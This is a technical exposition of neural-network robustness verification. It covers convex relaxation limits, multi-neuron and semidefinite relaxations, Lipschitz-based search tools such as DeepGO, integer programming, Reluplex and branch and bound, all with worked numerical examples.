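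The same limit applies to bounds obtained through duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose feasible points all give sound lower bounds on the minimum of the first. Back-substitution with fixed lines picks one such point. Salman and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the dual of the original problem, with the ReLUs left as they are, has the same optimum as the triangle program.

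They then measured how much precision the fast methods lose by not solving the linear program exactly. Their full method solves linear programs for the upper and lower limits of every hidden neuron, then one for each rival class. They compared it with a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter, from the same family as Fast-Lin. They estimate that verifying ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take one machine about 11 days, at about 10 seconds per program. They ran the experiments on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

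The table gives accuracies for a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Integer programming is exact, but each problem had a one-hour time limit.

| Training | ε | Certified, fast method | Certified, linear programs | Certified, integer programming | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
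| Certified, on the fast bound | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the adversarially trained network, solving the triangle programs exactly certified about 10% more of the test images. Integer programming certified a further 27%, all robust images that the triangle relaxation is too loose to certify. The loss of precision is small for the network with certified training, which produced weights that suit the fast bound.

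Salman and colleagues compared certified radii on convolutional networks, using ten images per network. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network with two convolutional layers, the average radius rose from 0.0150 with the fast method to 0.0189 with linear programs, while the attack needed 0.0527. Solving the linear programs exactly closed about a tenth of the gap between the fast method and the attack. With four convolutional layers, the radius rose from 0.0061 to 0.0088, while the attack needed 0.0433. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the radius was 0.0075 with the fast method and 0.0085 with linear programs, and the attack needed 0.0201.

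Some of the remaining gap may be due to the attack missing closer adversarial examples. The radii are also approximate, because the search for the larger ones used steps of 5% of the fast method's radius. For the small MNIST network with certified training, the improvement from 0.1532 to 0.1608 is just one step. Even so, based on the accuracy figures, most of the loss on ordinarily and adversarially trained networks almost certainly comes from the relaxation and not from solving it approximately.

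### Relating several neurons at once

One way past the barrier is to relax several ReLUs together. The two-layer network from the discussion of back-substitution illustrates this. Its first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(v₁ + v₂) and h₂ = ReLU(v₁ − v₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Relaxing each ReLU with a separate triangle allows h₁ + h₂ to reach 3, but its true maximum is 2, because raising v₂ increases v₁ + v₂ and lowers v₁ − v₂. The triangle program gives a lower bound of −4.5 on the output, the same as back-substitution. Adding the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 raises the bound to −4, the true minimum.

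In 2019 Singh and colleagues introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes up to k unstable ReLUs in a layer jointly, and built the verifier kPoly on it. PRIMA, published in 2022, replaces the exact convex hulls of these groups with approximations that take less time to compute. Relaxing ReLUs in groups takes much more computation than relaxing each one separately with a triangle, because a layer with 500 unstable ReLUs contains 124,750 pairs, and a group of k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive states. Verifiers therefore have to choose which groups to relax. They can also add joint constraints as cutting planes during branch and bound.

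Grouping unstable ReLUs does not tighten the relaxation in the four-pixel example, which has only one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation in such cases.

The remedy in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) is to relate a single ReLU to all the inputs of its affine map instead of only to their weighted sum. For r₃ this gives

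r₃ ≤ p₃ − 0.4.

The inequality is sound because r₃ is either 0 or p₃ + p₄ − 1, and neither exceeds p₃ − 0.4 when p₃ is at least 0.4 and p₄ is at most 0.6. Substituting it into the margin cancels p₃ and leaves m ≥ 1.15 − p₁, which is at least 0.15. The margin's exact minimum is 0.15, and this bound exceeds the 0.05 limit because the constraint uses p₃ and p₄ separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports experiments in which a fast propagation method using such inequalities beat the strongest possible verifier within the barrier.

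Semidefinite relaxations relate neurons through their products. The conditions r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0 exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output r. In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed treating each product of two values as a new unknown, collecting these unknowns in a matrix, and requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products must be. This keeps some of the dependence between neurons in a layer. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle program can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has a single neuron, while the semidefinite one is tighter on other networks. They also note that this early version handled only ReLU, and not operations such as max pooling.

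The matrix in a semidefinite relaxation grows with the square of the number of neurons, so 10,000 neurons need about 50 million distinct entries. SDP-CROWN, introduced in 2025, avoids solving this large problem by deriving linear bounds from the relaxation and using them within ordinary bound propagation. The coupling it captures comes from a bound on ℓ2 distance, which limits the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it is less relevant to the ℓ∞ box.

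### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

The experiments don't show whether a network built or trained differently could avoid these losses. A series of theorems addresses this question. They concern which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds well on every input box, not just on boxes around test images.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, summarise the two main earlier results, both about intervals. In 2020 Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any error δ > 0, there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box. So an accurate classifier that intervals can certify can exist even though interval arithmetic is loose. But the theorem proves only that such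 a network exists, not that training will find one, and it does not apply to an already trained CNN.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| in a way that lets intervals give its exact range on every box. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gets the interval [0, 2] when x lies between −1 and 1, although |x| never exceeds 1. This result is compatible with the earlier theorem because other networks can make the error as small as desired, though never zero on every box. A small error matters for certification only when the true margin is also small.

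Baader and colleagues prove that the tighter triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, including |x|. Relaxing a whole layer jointly extends this result to all continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable, and one hidden layer is enough.

With two inputs, however, the triangle fails on a function as simple as max(x, y). On the unit square, the natural network, y + ReLU(x − y), has the same triangle upper bound as CNN-Cert's rule for max pooling, which reaches 1.5 where the maximum is 1. The proof shows that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem:

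1. Near some point on the line x = y, every ReLU in the network either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line.
2. In this neighbourhood, a network with a linear term and one ReLU(x − y) can replace the original without loosening its triangle bounds.
3. To compute the maximum, the replacement has to be y + ReLU(x − y), whose bounds are inexact.

A trained CNN with many inputs will usually contain creases like the one in max(x, y), so exact triangle bounds on every box are unrealistic. But the theorem does not give the size of the error for a given image, and a certificate needs only a positive bound. The theorem also applies only to maxima built from ReLUs. A verifier that handles max pooling as a single operation gets the correct upper bound of 1 from the interval rule.

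Mao and colleagues extend the negative result to joint relaxations. They consider the tightest method that relaxes each layer separately, which computes the convex hull of the entire layer's behaviour. The method is exact for a network with one hidden layer, because the margin is then linear in the hidden values, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. It can be inexact for networks with more hidden layers.

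Their example has two hidden values, u₁ and u₂, which can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint, (1, 1). The convex hull of the reachable pairs still contains the midpoint. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a minimum of 1 over the reachable pairs but is 0 at the midpoint. If the margin were this value minus 0.5, its true minimum would be 0.5, but no relaxation of this kind could prove it positive. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

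Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not help in general. Mao and colleagues show that if the layers relaxed together make up any fixed fraction of the depth below 100%, the method fails on some network. They construct this network by taking one like the network above and inserting layers that pass their input through unchanged between its two halves. The result also holds for sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent networks. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

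These networks are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show how much precision a joint relaxation loses on a trained CNN. It does rule out a complete verifier that relies only on a fixed convex relaxation. For every ReLU network and input region, there is an equivalent network that the layer-by-layer method bounds exactly, but building it requires knowing the exact answer in advance. In practice, verifiers achieve completeness by splitting the problem into pieces. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, splitting needs no more pieces with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with triangles, and sometimes exponentially fewer. However, each piece takes much longer to bound, so the total running time may not be shorter.

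### Sampling the pre-activation bounds

PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, computes tighter bounds but no longer guarantees that they hold. It runs the network on random inputs from the box and uses the range of values observed at each neuron as that neuron's pre-activation bounds. It then draws the bounding lines and computes the margin bound as usual.

The statistical guarantee starts from a result by Samuel Wilks. If n points are sampled independently from the box, then with probability at least 1 − Rⁿ, at most a fraction 1 − R of the box gives values beyond one end of the sampled range. For R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, this takes 4,603 samples. The result doesn't limit how far the missed values may lie outside the range, so Marzari and colleagues add bounds on the size of the error, using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small observations.

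PT-LiRPA reportedly certifies radii up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those of two earlier probabilistic methods, and up to 3.62 times as large as those of worst-case verifiers. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with worst-case verifiers is between different kinds of claim. PT-LiRPA gives answers with at least 99% confidence, including for some competition problems that formal verifiers leave undecided, but it is not sound in the sense used for certificates. Adversarial examples can occupy far less than a thousandth of a box, and random samples of a high-dimensional box rarely come near its extremes.

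The two-layer network from their paper shows how an error can arise. Suppose the sampled values of a never exceed 20, but its true maximum is 22. The upper line then passes below the ReLU at a = 22, and back-substitution gives a lower bound of −31.7 on y, which is above the true minimum of −33. If the margin were y + 32, the method would report it as positive, although its true minimum is −1.

Sampled ranges can still help with diagnosis without affecting any certificate. They are at least as narrow as the true ranges, so using them in place of the computed pre-activation bounds gives roughly the best margin bound that tightening those bounds could achieve. If that margin bound is still negative, further tightening is unlikely to help, and the verifier needs joint constraints or a search that splits the problem.

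## Global optimisation over the input with a Lipschitz constant

A verifier can also search the box of allowed images directly. It runs the network on chosen images and uses a limit on the margin's rate of change to bound the margin everywhere else. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its values at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. If K is valid for the margin in the ℓ∞ distance, a single run at the centre of the box gives

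m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Kε for every allowed image x′.

In the four-pixel example, the margin at the given image is 0.35 and the smallest valid Lipschitz constant K over the box is 2. The bound is 0.35 − 2 · 0.1 = 0.15, which is the true minimum. Such a small constant is hard to find for larger networks. When K is too large for one run to determine whether the network is robust, the verifier can evaluate more images so that each bound only has to cover a short distance.

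### Lipschitz constants of convolutional layers

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the layers combined. If one layer at most doubles a change in its input and the next at most triples it, the two together enlarge the change at most sixfold.

For an affine layer in the ℓ∞ distance, the Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so its constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one filter, taken over all input channels. ReLU, average pooling and max pooling never enlarge a change, so their constant is 1. At a residual connection, the constants of the two branches add.

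Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, extend the list to other activations. For a layer whose affine part has constant ‖W‖, they give ½‖W‖ with sigmoid activation and ‖W‖ with hyperbolic tangent. For the sigmoid, ¼‖W‖ is enough, because its slope never exceeds ¼. Their expression for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, contains the scores where the derivative contains the probabilities. A valid constant for softmax is ½, so if no score changes by more than t, no probability changes by more than t/2.

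In the four-pixel example, the convolution has Lipschitz constant 2 and the final layer has constant 3. Their product, 6, gives a lower bound of 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25, the same as interval propagation. The product cannot give a tighter bound than interval propagation at any depth, because it applies each layer's largest sum of absolute weights to every neuron in that layer, whereas interval propagation uses each neuron's own weights.

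Bounding the slopes over the box gives a smaller constant. The first two ReLUs in the example are always active, and the third has a slope s between 0 and 1. The margin's slopes with respect to the four pixels are −1, 0, 1 − s and −s. Bounding the absolute value of each slope separately gives a constant of 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, which proves a margin of at least 0.05. The true constant is 2 because the absolute values of the last two slopes always add up to 1. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced together with Fast-Lin, derives a constant from slope bounds in a similar way.

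### The sawtooth bound

DeepGO, the tool by Ruan and colleagues, uses a Lipschitz constant together with many evaluations. When only one pixel varies, the search for the smallest margin goes as follows:

1. Evaluate the margin at both ends of the pixel's range.
2. From each evaluated point, draw lines that fall away on both sides with slope K. The margin cannot lie below these lines, which together form a sawtooth.
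3. Take the lowest point of the sawtooth as the lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest margin evaluated so far as the upper bound.
4. Stop if the two bounds differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, evaluate the margin where the sawtooth is lowest and return to step 2.

Between neighbouring points y₁ and y₂ with margins w₁ and w₂, the two lines meet at

y = (y₁ + y₂)/2 − (w₂ − w₁)/(2K),

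where their height is (w₁ + w₂)/2 − K(y₂ − y₁)/2.

We can apply this to the running example with p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.8 and p₄ = 0.5 fixed, p₃ varying from 0.4 to 0.6, and K = 2. The margin is 0.15 at p₃ = 0.4 and 0.25 at p₃ = 0.6. The lines from these two points meet at p₃ = 0.475 with a height of 0, which does not yet prove that the margin is positive. The actual margin there is 0.225. Adding this point replaces the tooth with two shallower ones, whose lowest points are both at 0.1125, so the margin is positive over the whole range. Two more evaluations, one in each tooth, raise the lower bound to about 0.141. The true minimum is 0.15, at p₃ = 0.4.

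Each new tooth's height is the average of the old tooth's height and the margin found there. Until the search stops, that margin exceeds the old height by more than the tolerance, so each evaluation raises the tooth by more than half the tolerance. A larger K makes the teeth deeper and the search longer. With K = 10, the first lower bound would be −0.8 instead of 0. With K = 1, the steepest slope on this line, one evaluation between the ends would give exactly 0.15.

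### Several pixels at once

DeepGO searches over two pixels by nesting one search inside another. The outer search varies the first pixel, and each of its evaluations is a complete inner search over the second. This works because the minimum over the second pixel changes at a rate of at most K as the first pixel's value changes. Each additional pixel adds a level of nesting.

Each inner search finds its minimum only to within the tolerance, and Ruan and colleagues show that these errors add up over the levels. With eight pixels and a tolerance of 0.05 at each level, the total error could reach 0.4. To keep the final lower bound sound, each inner search can return its lower bound to the level above instead of the lowest margin it evaluated.

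Because the searches are nested, each added pixel multiplies the number of evaluations. At ten evaluations per pixel, eight pixels need 10⁸ runs of the network, which take about 28 hours at 1,000 runs per second. All 784 pixels of an MNIST image would need 10⁷⁸⁴ runs. Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that keeps all the inner searches open and continues with the most promising one. This can save work, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the worst case.

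### Does the cost depend on the size of the network?

Ruan and colleagues claim that DeepGO's performance does not depend on network size. They first tested this on six networks with two inputs and one output, comparing DeepGO with Reluplex and with Sherlock, a tool from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that alternates local search with mixed-integer programming.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | DeepGO | Sherlock | Reluplex |
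|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 × 200 | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 1 × 500 | 6.8 s | 17.8 s | over 1 hour |
| 1 × 500 (another function) | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | over 1 hour |
| 1 × 1,000 | 1.8 s | 7 min 58 s | over 1 hour |
| 6 × 250 | 15.1 s | 9 min 48 s | over 1 hour |

DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, and Ruan and colleagues report that it was 36 times as fast as Sherlock. Almost all of this advantage comes from the last two networks. On the first four, DeepGO was 1.4 to 4.8 times as fast.

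The comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because Ruan and colleagues took the times for Sherlock and Reluplex from the Sherlock paper, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained their own networks on the same functions, with inputs from 0 to 10 instead of the original −1 to 1. They give the tolerance as 0.01, which Reluplex used, but Sherlock used 0.001. They also describe the baseline machine as a 23-core workstation, more powerful than their notebook computer with 16 GB of memory. But the Sherlock paper used that workstation for a different experiment and obtained the times in the table on a MacBook Pro with three cores and 8 GB of memory.

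DeepGO's reported times support a weaker version of the claim. It needed less time for 1,000 neurons than for 500, and only 15 seconds for the six-layer network. The number of evaluations depends on the tolerance, the number of free inputs and the Lipschitz constant K, but not directly on the number of neurons. Network size still matters indirectly, because each evaluation takes longer on a larger network and steeper slopes require more evaluations. Two free inputs are also close to the best case for this kind of search.

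Ruan and colleagues argue that it is better for running time to grow exponentially with the number of changed inputs than with the number of neurons, because networks usually have far more neurons than inputs. AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, has about 650,000 neurons and roughly 150,000 inputs. Searching over all of those inputs is also impossible, so the approach has an advantage only when most inputs stay fixed.

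### Eight free pixels on convolutional networks

The second experiment used seven convolutional MNIST networks with 5 to 19 layers and test accuracies of 95% to 99%. Ruan and colleagues shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and chose four groups of eight pixels by hand. For each of 20 images, they let the pixels in one group take any value from 0 to 1 and fixed the other 188. This region differs from an ℓ∞ ball, where every pixel can change but only slightly.

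For one unaltered image of a 0, the shallowest network gave the correct class a probability of 99.95%. DeepGO computed that this probability would stay between 74.36% and 99.98% for all values of one group of pixels. If these bounds are right, the label could not change, because a class with a probability above 50% is always the predicted one. But if the tolerance of 0.05 applied at each of the eight levels and the errors added up, the true minimum could be below 50% even though the computed minimum is 74%.

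No network was safe for every image and group. On an image of a 9, the probability of the correct class stayed above 94.2% for one network. For the deepest network, DeepGO found an altered version of the image that lowered this probability to 1.8% and changed the label to 8. Such a counterexample is valid whatever Lipschitz constant the search used, because running the network on the image confirms it.

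The paper gives no running times for this experiment. Seven networks, 20 images and four groups make 560 cases, which would take nearly two years at 28 hours each. Ruan and colleagues therefore probably used far fewer than ten evaluations per pixel, or ran them much faster than 1,000 per second. The results show that the search can handle a 19-layer network with eight free pixels, but they give little information about how the running time grows with depth.

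### A constant estimated from samples

The sawtooth is a sound lower bound only if K is at least as large as the steepest slope. DeepGO does not compute K from the weights in its practical version. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiplies it by a factor η greater than 1:

K = η · max |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|.

In the one-pixel search above, the two ends give a slope of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. With η = 1.5, K would be 0.75, although the margin has a slope of 1 over part of the interval. The resulting lower bound, 0.125, happens to be correct because the minimum lies at an end that the search has already evaluated.

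In other cases the estimate produces a false certificate. Suppose the margin is |p − 0.5| − 0.05, which a network can compute with two ReLUs, and p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The margin is 0.05 at both ends, so the estimated slope and K are both 0. The sawtooth is then a flat line at 0.05, the upper and lower bounds agree, and the search stops with a positive minimum. But at p = 0.5 the margin is −0.05. Evaluating more points at the start would reveal this dip, but a narrower one could still lie between the points of any finite set.

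Ruan and colleagues argue that estimating K from samples does not compromise convergence, because the estimate approaches η times the steepest slope as the number of evaluations grows without limit. This holds if the evaluated points eventually fill the whole range. But DeepGO stops after finitely many evaluations, and it can stop before it has explored the range if K is too small. The convergence proof therefore supports a certificate only when K is known to be large enough, which sampling cannot guarantee.

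*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem in practice. Its tool, DeepAgn, extends DeepGO to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and uses the same rule for estimating K. In one test, DeepAgn returned a false safe radius with K fixed at 0.1. It found the correct radius with K at 1 or above, but larger values took longer. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of perturbed pixels.

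DeepAgn needs only the network's output probabilities, so it can analyse a network whose weights are secret. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a deep convolutional network that classifies one-second audio clips. They varied seven of the 8,000 values in a clip and reported an exact maximum safe radius of 0.1591. That radius is exact only if the Lipschitz constant they used was large enough. Without the weights, no finite number of runs can establish such a constant, because two networks can agree on every tested input and differ elsewhere. A verifier that issues certificates should therefore derive the constant from the weights, even though this usually gives a larger constant and a longer search.

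### Searching over discrete changes

Other tools replace the continuous box with a finite set of changes. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV, which searches the hidden layers as well as the input. The user specifies a region and a set of small steps, and DLV uses the logic solver Z3 to help check whether any sequence of steps changes the label. If it finds none, DLV moves to the next layer and refines the steps there.

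DLV's guarantee requires steps small enough that any change of label within a step also appears at one of its ends. Huang and colleagues call computing such steps impractical, and DLV uses a weaker requirement in practice. With this weaker requirement, the search can miss a change of label. In their smallest experiment, on a network that classifies points in a plane, all nine points that DLV checked in the input layer had the same label, although the region around them contained points with a different one. The search detected the change only when it continued in the first hidden layer.

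A search in steps of one grey level would cover every possible digital image, but there are far too many to check. DLV instead selects some of the values in a layer and assumes that groups of them, called features, can be searched independently. On VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights, it considered up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer. It found a misclassification of one street sign after changing 6,346 values and reported another sign as safe. The safe result covers only the selected values and steps, so it is much weaker than robustness over an ℓ∞ ball.

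*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepGame, which searches a grid of images for the nearest adversarial example. It assumes that the user knows a valid Lipschitz constant. If the smallest margin at a grid image is g and all margins have Lipschitz constant K, every image within a distance g/K of that image has the same label. When neighbouring grid values differ by τ, each image in the region lies within ℓ∞ distance τ/2 of a grid image. If g/K is at least τ/2 for every grid image, the search finds the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within τ/2.

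This condition is very restrictive when the region contains an adversarial example. The region then includes a point where two classes tie, so the nearest grid image has a margin of at most Kτ/2. The condition can hold only if this margin is exactly Kτ/2, however fine the grid is. The condition is more useful for proving that a region contains no adversarial examples.

The number of grid images also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. To decide where to look first, Wu and colleagues treat the search as a game in which one player selects a group of pixels and the other changes a pixel within it. One algorithm looks for closer adversarial examples, while another tries to prove that none exist within increasing distances. On one MNIST image, the first found an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of 2.84 (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The second proved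 safety only up to 0.012, and each step took minutes to hours.

### When to search over the input

Layer-by-layer propagation bounds the effect of all pixels together, so it can handle an ℓ∞ ball with hundreds of free pixels. But its bounds loosen with depth, and running the same pass again does not tighten them. A Lipschitz search can make the bound as tight as required and works with any Lipschitz-continuous layer, but it is practical only for a few free inputs.

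The search can vary a parameter of an image transformation instead of individual pixels. For example, a change in brightness adds the same number t to every pixel, so the search needs to vary only t. The ℓ∞ distance between two such images equals the absolute difference between their values of t, so an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant for the margin as a function of the pixels is also valid for the margin as a function of t.

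ReluVal combines the two approaches. It searches over the input by splitting the input box, and it bounds the network's output on each piece with symbolic intervals instead of a Lipschitz constant K. Its bounds are therefore sound without estimating K from samples.

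## Exact answers by integer programming and branch and bound

A verifier can also find the exact minimum of a margin by searching over the states of the ReLUs. Once it fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is affine and a linear program gives the smallest margin for that combination. Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so the search is practical only if the verifier can rule out most of them in large groups. Integer programming uses a general-purpose solver to rule them out, while branch-and-bound verifiers written for neural networks use fast linear bounds.

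### One binary variable for each unstable ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use one to describe a ReLU exactly. For a ReLU with input z, output r and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·a
- r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = z, so the first requires z ≥ 0. If a is 0, the first and third force r = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. So a indicates whether the ReLU is active. The input box, affine layers and stable ReLUs keep their linear constraints from the triangle program. A max-pooling block needs one binary variable per value. Exactly one of them must equal 1, and it marks the largest value.

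In the four-pixel example, only r₃ needs a binary variable, a. With a = 0 the margin is −p₁ + p₃ + 0.75, and with a = 1 it is −p₁ − p₄ + 1.75. Both have a minimum of 0.15 over the box, so the solver returns 0.15, the true minimum.

### How pre-activation bounds decide the speed

A solver does not start by trying combinations. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two constraints gives

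r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The solver's first bound is therefore the triangle bound, 0.05 in the example, with a = 0.5. The solver then sets a to 0 and to 1 in turn and bounds each case again.

Loose pre-activation bounds slow this down in two ways. First, they make some stable ReLUs look unstable, and each of those adds a binary variable. Reducing the number of unstable ReLUs from 40 to 20 lowers the worst-case number of combinations from about a trillion to about a million. Second, loose pre-activation bounds weaken the first bound on the margin. If the verifier knew only that z₃ lies between −2 and 2, the linear program would allow r₃ to reach 1 when z₃ is 0, and the first bound would be −0.85. In a network with many ReLUs, a bound this loose forces the solver to fix many of them before it can discard a case.

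Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten the bounds before the search. They compute interval bounds first, then solve linear programs only for the ReLUs that those bounds leave unstable. They report that their verifier found nearest adversarial examples two to three orders of magnitude faster than the previous state of the art.

Integer programming does worse when many ReLUs stay unstable. Salman and colleagues studied an adversarially trained MNIST network with only 200 ReLUs, and integer programming may still have left up to 18.5% of the images undecided. Current tools use integer programming selectively. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses it on smaller networks, after computing tight bounds for the hidden layers with α-CROWN.

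### Reluplex and later logic-based solvers

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and delays choosing between the two states of a ReLU for as long as it can. It treats the input z and output r of each ReLU as separate variables and first looks for values that satisfy only the linear constraints. If it finds, for example, z = 0 and r = 0.15, it changes one of them to restore r = max(0, z) and continues. It considers the two states separately only if the same ReLU repeatedly needs repair. Its successor, Marabou, supports more kinds of layers.

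NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, borrows a technique from solvers for logic puzzles. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, such a solver records the combination responsible as a new rule, so it never explores it again. In NeuralSAT, the choices are ReLU states, and it uses over-approximations of the network to detect contradictions.

Kaulen and colleagues' report shows how much faster exact verification has become on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

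The 2025 competition also included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles, much like those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The puzzles had between 2 and 100 variables. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the other 50 puzzles unsolvable. Tools can evidently solve random puzzles of this size despite the problem's worst-case hardness, although much larger ones could still be too hard.

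### Branch and bound step by step

In 2018 Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex, integer programming and several other exact methods are all forms of branch and bound. For a single margin, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, return "robust".
2. Search for a counterexample with an attack. If the attack finds one, return it.
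3. Pick an unstable ReLU or a pixel and split the problem into two. For a ReLU, one subproblem has z ≤ 0 and the other has z ≥ 0. For a pixel, each subproblem gets half of its range.
4. Bound the margin in each subproblem and discard every subproblem with a positive lower bound.
5. Return to step 3 with a remaining subproblem. If none remain, return "robust". If time runs out, return "unknown".

At any point in the search, the smallest lower bound among the open and discarded subproblems is a sound lower bound on the margin, so a verifier can stop early and keep an improved bound.

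In the four-pixel example, back-substitution already proves robustness at step 1, with a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin. To find the exact minimum, we can split z₃ at zero, which makes the third ReLU linear in each half: r₃ is 0 where z₃ ≤ 0 and equals z₃ where z₃ ≥ 0. The smallest margin is 0.15 in both halves, so a single split is enough to find the exact minimum.

The split helps only when the bounding method can use the constraint it adds. Interval propagation gives a bound of −0.05 in the half where z₃ ≤ 0. In the other half, it still combines the largest r₃ with the smallest r₂, so the bound remains −0.25.

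The table shows the results for this example and the largest radius at which each method certifies the image, with the box clipped to valid pixel values.

| Method | Lower bound at ε = 0.1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.25 | 0.058 |
| Symbolic expressions, with a constant range for r₃ | −0.05 | 0.0875 |
| Linear relaxation of r₃ | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Integer programming or branch and bound | 0.15 | 0.25 |

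For radii between 0.1 and 0.25, the true minimum is 0.25 − ε. Exact search therefore certifies every radius below 0.25, which is twice the limit of the linear relaxation. Above 0.15, the second ReLU is also unstable, so the search may need more than one split.

Splitting on ReLUs is complete because there are finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and the margin is affine in each fully split subproblem, so a linear program can find its exact minimum. Splitting on pixels is slightly weaker. The bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, so if the smallest margin is not zero, the search eventually proves that it is positive or finds an input with a negative margin. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search might continue forever without hitting the input where the classes tie.

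### Where to split

Some splits are more useful than others. In the example, halving the range of either p₃ or p₄ raises the bound from 0.05 to about 0.083. Halving the range of p₁ leaves the bound at 0.05, because the relaxation loses nothing on that pixel. A verifier that kept splitting p₁ would double its work each time without improving the bound.

A simple way to choose which ReLU to split is to estimate how much each one's relaxation lowers the bound. The upper line lies at most −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU. This gap times the size of the neuron's coefficient in the back-substituted margin estimates the possible improvement. For r₃ the estimate is 1 · 0.1 = 0.1, which is exactly what the split recovers. The estimate is rougher in deeper networks, because a split in an early layer also tightens the pre-activation bounds of later layers. A verifier can shortlist several ReLUs this way,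 compute a quick bound for splitting each, and choose the split with the best bound.

Input splitting suits problems with few free inputs, and ReLU splitting suits images. PyRAT accordingly splits the inputs of small problems and the neurons of larger ReLU networks.

Splitting z₃ at zero cuts the input box diagonally, along p₃ + p₄ = 1. Splitting individual pixel ranges can only approximate this cut. If both p₃ and p₄ have range w after repeated halving, the worst remaining box has a bound of 0.15 − w/2, which never reaches 0.15. For a deeper ReLU, the boundary between the two states can bend where earlier ReLUs change state.

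Work from 2026 generalises these choices by splitting along arbitrary hyperplanes, where a linear expression in the inputs equals a chosen constant. Such a split can combine many pixels and need not follow the boundary of any ReLU. There are also many more possible splits, so choosing a good one can take more computation.

### Adding split constraints to back-substitution

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every subproblem. Ordinary back-substitution is much faster, but it uses a split only to replace the ReLU with 0 or z. It still minimises over the entire input box, including images on the other side of the split.

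*Beta-CROWN* (2021) corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. If a subproblem requires z ≥ 0, then βz is never negative there, so subtracting it from a lower bound gives another lower bound. Outside the subproblem, z is negative and subtracting βz raises the expression, so images there stop lowering the bound.

The variant of the running example in which r₃ has a plus sign shows the effect. Where z₃ ≥ 0, the margin is

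−p₁ + 2p₃ + p₄ − 0.25.

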